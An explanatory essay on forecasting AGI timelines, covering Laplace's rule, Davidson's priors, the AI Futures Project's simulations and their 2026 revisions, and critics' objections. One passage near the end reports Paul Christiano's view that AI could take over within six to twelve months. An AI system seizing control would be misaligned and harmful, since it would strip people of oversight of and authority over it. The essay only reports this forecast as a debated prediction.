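If an event has never happened, a forecaster can start from how long people have tried to bring it about. Under a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace published in the eighteenth century, the chance that the next attempt succeeds after n failures is 1/(n + 2). AI became a research field in 1956. If each of the 70 years since then counts as a failed attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task people can, the chance of success in 2027 is 1/72, or 1.4%. The chance of success within the next k years is k/(n + 1 + k), so the chance within ten years is 10/81, or about 12%.

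The trouble is that the same rule would have given AI's founders a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. In *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson replaced this starting assumption with one drawn from comparable cases, such as other ambitious goals in science and technology. If the chance in the first year was about 1 in 300, the formula becomes k/(n + 299 + k), and the chance of AGI in the next ten years falls to

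10 ÷ (70 + 299 + 10) = 2.6%.

Davidson also counted attempts by the growth of research effort or compute instead of by calendar year. When those inputs grow quickly, each year counts as more attempts, so a change in their growth changes the forecast. Combining these approaches, he put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%.

No one can tell whether 8% was right from a single event that has not yet happened. Starting from 8% keeps forecasters from treating AGI as impossible or inevitable, but the figure leaves out almost everything people know about the technology. When forecasters count by calendar year, 2026 is one more failure to develop AGI, just like 1975, even though AI solved long-standing problems in mathematics in 2026.

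### Mixing the regimes

A forecaster who cannot tell which regime applies can give each one a probability and combine the forecasts. Suppose some measure of AI ability must double eight more times to reach an important threshold. Under the old trend it doubles once a year and gets there in eight years. Under a possible new trend it doubles four times a year and gets there in two. If the forecaster gives the old trend 70% and the new one 30%, the average date is

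0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2 years away.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that the old trend continues and reaches the threshold in eight years, and a 30% chance that a new trend reaches it in two. The average is 6.2 years, but neither trend reaches the threshold then. A government that prepared for that date would be more than four years late if the new trend is real, and almost two years early if it is not. The average also depends on what the forecaster averages. Averaging the growth rates instead of the dates gives 1.9 doublings a year, which reaches the threshold in 4.2 years. The median date is eight years away, and quoting it alone would hide the 30% chance that the threshold is only two years away. It is more useful to publish both dates with their probabilities.

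A forecast that mixes two trends can also change quickly. After six months, the old trend implies half a doubling and the new one implies two. Suppose the forecaster observes 1.5 doublings, and measurements are typically off by 0.5. That result is about 4.5 times as likely under the new trend, so the new trend's probability rises from 30% to 66%, and the average forecast date moves from 6.2 years after the start to about four. A shift this large doesn't mean the forecaster made a mistake.

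Combining forecasts has generally worked well. In a 2018 competition that Spyros Makridakis and colleagues ran on 100,000 data series, 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations. But averaging helps most when the forecasts' errors are independent, and it cannot make up for a regime that none of the forecasts included.

The weights are the hardest part, because there are few past cases to base them on. One approach is to ask forecasters in advance how they would react to particular evidence. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters. In one question, respondents estimated how likely it was that, if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027, AI progress would then become more than three times as fast. Such answers make it harder to explain away a surprising result afterwards.

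### A simulation with compute and software as separate inputs

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, tries to model the causes of a change in trend directly. The scenario's *Timelines Forecast* relied partly on extrapolating METR's time horizons to the point where AI could do all of an AI company's coding. In December, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced that approach with a simulation.

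The simulation, like Bio Anchors, measures progress in effective compute, but it lets AI change how fast effective compute grows. Compute and the number of human researchers follow projected trends. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more of the coding, which speeds up experiments. The benefit of each experiment depends on "research taste", the skill of choosing what to test, which AI also acquires. The results improve software, which raises effective compute further. Since hardware and software are separate inputs, the group can slow the growth of data centres and see how much this feedback loop slows down.

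The pace can therefore change within the simulation without anyone choosing the date. But the simulation covers only the mechanisms the group built into it. Until August 2026, for instance, it left out the time needed to train a new AI model before new software could take effect. When the group added that delay, very fast takeoffs became less likely.

The forecasts centre on three milestones. The leading company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company has a Superhuman AI Researcher when, for research as a whole, it would prefer AI researchers alone to the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI matches or beats top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks.

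The new simulation's date for full automation of coding was three to five years later than that of the group's earlier model, largely because the simulation included less help from AI before that point. The group knew this was a weak part of the model. When a reader praised the change, one author replied on the AI Futures Project blog that he was eager for real data on such speed-ups to compare with the model's predictions.

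In April 2026 the group moved its forecasts back towards earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave several reasons, including better AI coding agents and a shorter doubling time for METR's horizons. Co-author Daniel Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. That change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the four-month doubling time he was then using. The table shows the median dates that he and his co-author Eli Lifland gave for an Automated Coder.

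| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

A forecaster who can predict the direction of the next revision should already have changed the forecast. Several revisions in the same direction suggest that a forecaster is reacting too slowly. Two are too few to prove it, however, and the December 2025 revision had gone the other way.

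### Scoring the scenario

The group also checked how fast events were moving compared with its scenario. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored each measurable prediction, with 1 meaning that reality kept pace with the scenario and 0.5 meaning that it moved half as fast. The average was about 0.65 over categories of prediction and 0.75 over individual predictions, but they considered the latter a worse guide.

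The results varied widely around the average. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The scenario predicted that the best score on a well-known coding benchmark would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. METR's time horizons grew at either 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace, depending on whether the comparison used a typical run of the 2025 model or the curve the group had originally published, which contained an error. AI's contribution to software research was behind the prediction, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how large it was to begin with.

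The score can be turned into a date. The scenario has a takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, which begins 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after it. At 65% of the pace, those periods become

21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months and 33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months,

so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and research staff to slow down, and with that adjustment their simulation gave mid-2028 to mid-2030. By July the score had risen to about 75%, which on the simple calculation moves the start to August 2027. This is again an extrapolation at constant speed, and a poor way to anticipate a change of pace.

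### The August model

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) stopped relying only on time horizons to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Nobody knew what time horizon such a system would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Each author then combined the three methods using their own weights.

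They explained uplift with a simpler model in which (uplift − 1) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that (uplift − 1) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would need an uplift of 20. The wait is then

log₂(19 ÷ 1) × 5 months ≈ 21 months,

which leads to May 2028. If uplift in August had really been 4, the figure Anthropic's staff had reported in April, the wait would be 13 months. If it had been 1.04, which Kokotajlo took as a rough lower bound from METR's trials, it would be 44 months. And if uplift was 2 but (uplift − 1) doubled every three and a half months, it would be 15.

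All three methods gave similar dates in the full model, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for each method and acknowledged that they might have unknowingly favoured their existing views. Their final forecasts, which included judgements about what the model left out, still varied widely. Kokotajlo gave an 80% probability that an Automated Coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

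### The November revision

Less than three months later, METR published its report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from it that AI alone was speeding up progress to about 1.7 times its historical pace. Crediting AI with 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives roughly this figure (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). They estimated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Under the August model, an acceleration that large by November had less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive in the group.

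The group left the model unchanged and filtered its many simulation runs, each of which used different values for the uncertain inputs. It kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those runs was February 2027. The date moved later when the group also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the rise in most of the runs that passed the first filter.

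Filtering is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise. But fewer than 4% of the August runs reached 1.7, so the new forecast rests on unusual combinations of inputs. These runs come from the extremes of the input ranges, which forecasters usually think about less carefully than the middle. If the model leaves out the real cause of the surprise, the surviving runs may match the 1.7 for the wrong reason and give a misleading date.

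The evidence is also less precise than the filter. METR said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's overall acceleration were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. If AI is still responsible for 80% of that acceleration on the same logarithmic scale, its contribution could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.4, and 1.2 would hardly have been surprising in August.

The group compared the filtered simulation with several simpler methods:

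| Method | Date of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Simulation filtered to match an acceleration of 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending AI's growing effect on research per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if a software explosion is possible | Some time in 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on automated research | Late 2027 |
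| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

The results span about 16 months, which is narrow given how different the methods look. But most of them depend on data from Anthropic or on METR's reading of those data, so one mistake there could shift several dates together. The simple extrapolations of research taste, staff reports and automated research leave out further speed-up from automation, so not all the early dates depend on an intelligence explosion. They do depend on the recent pace being real and lasting.

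All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They give a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. They looked for the error in their August model, including in its inputs and structure, but reached no firm conclusion. Until they find the error, they cannot know whether the filter corrected it or only hid it.

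Others revised their forecasts too. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that some experts now think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who had long argued for gradual progress, now thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks many people were correcting for having ignored earlier statements by Anthropic and OpenAI, and that some were overreacting. He also points out that small differences in acceleration lead to very different dates, as they do in the growth equation for software.

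### Objections to the new dates

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but changed his mind within weeks. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he objects that METR studied the automation of AI research, which is not the same as superintelligence. People who expect a long wait often argue that AI will need data from fields outside AI research, which will be slow to collect. METR's report has no evidence on this. The objection does not affect the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher, but it is a good reason to give less weight to the 35% to 65% for Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

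Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive should want them to run more experiments, so experiment compute has probably grown faster than before. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the growth rate of experiment compute would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

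Staff may also greatly overstate how much AI helps them. Tadepalli had earlier assumed that AI made each researcher seven times as fast. He now calculates that a company with that speed-up would rather lose 98% of its researchers than give up frontier AI, and he suspects that Anthropic's researchers would disagree. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues, or 30% of their team's compute, to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this to a speed-up factor of about 1.3 for each researcher and 1.10 to 1.12 for overall progress.

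That comparison probably understates the total effect, because GPT-5.2 was already helping. Tadepalli thinks the true effect is larger, though not by much. Multiplying his two factors, 1.24 and about 1.11, gives an acceleration of about 1.4. This is well below METR's main estimate of 1.9, but within the range METR considered unsurprising. His account can be right only if METR's estimate is too high or there is some further cause. If he is right, the filter at 1.7 selected the wrong runs.

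Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the curves forecasters extend do not describe real work. He compared them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the time horizons implied by capability scores were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The AI 2027 scenario was off by a factor of more than 100.

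A constant gap would delay the forecasts without changing their slope. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would be a delay of 20 months if horizons double every four months. But Naam found that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October, because AI's performance on real tasks improved much more slowly than the curves. If that continues, the delay will keep growing. Four months is a short period for measuring a slope, as the example of the new trend line showed, so this evidence has the same weakness as the evidence for the acceleration.

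The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the best-known AI forecasters earned their reputations by predicting technical progress, often by extrapolating straight lines on logarithmic graphs. Nardo finds that the technical predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo, held up, but most of the political and cultural ones did not. Politics now has more influence over what happens with AI, and none of the growth models includes it. The November forecasters call for a pause or a substantial slowdown, and if governments or companies agree, the dates could be wrong even if the model behind them is right.
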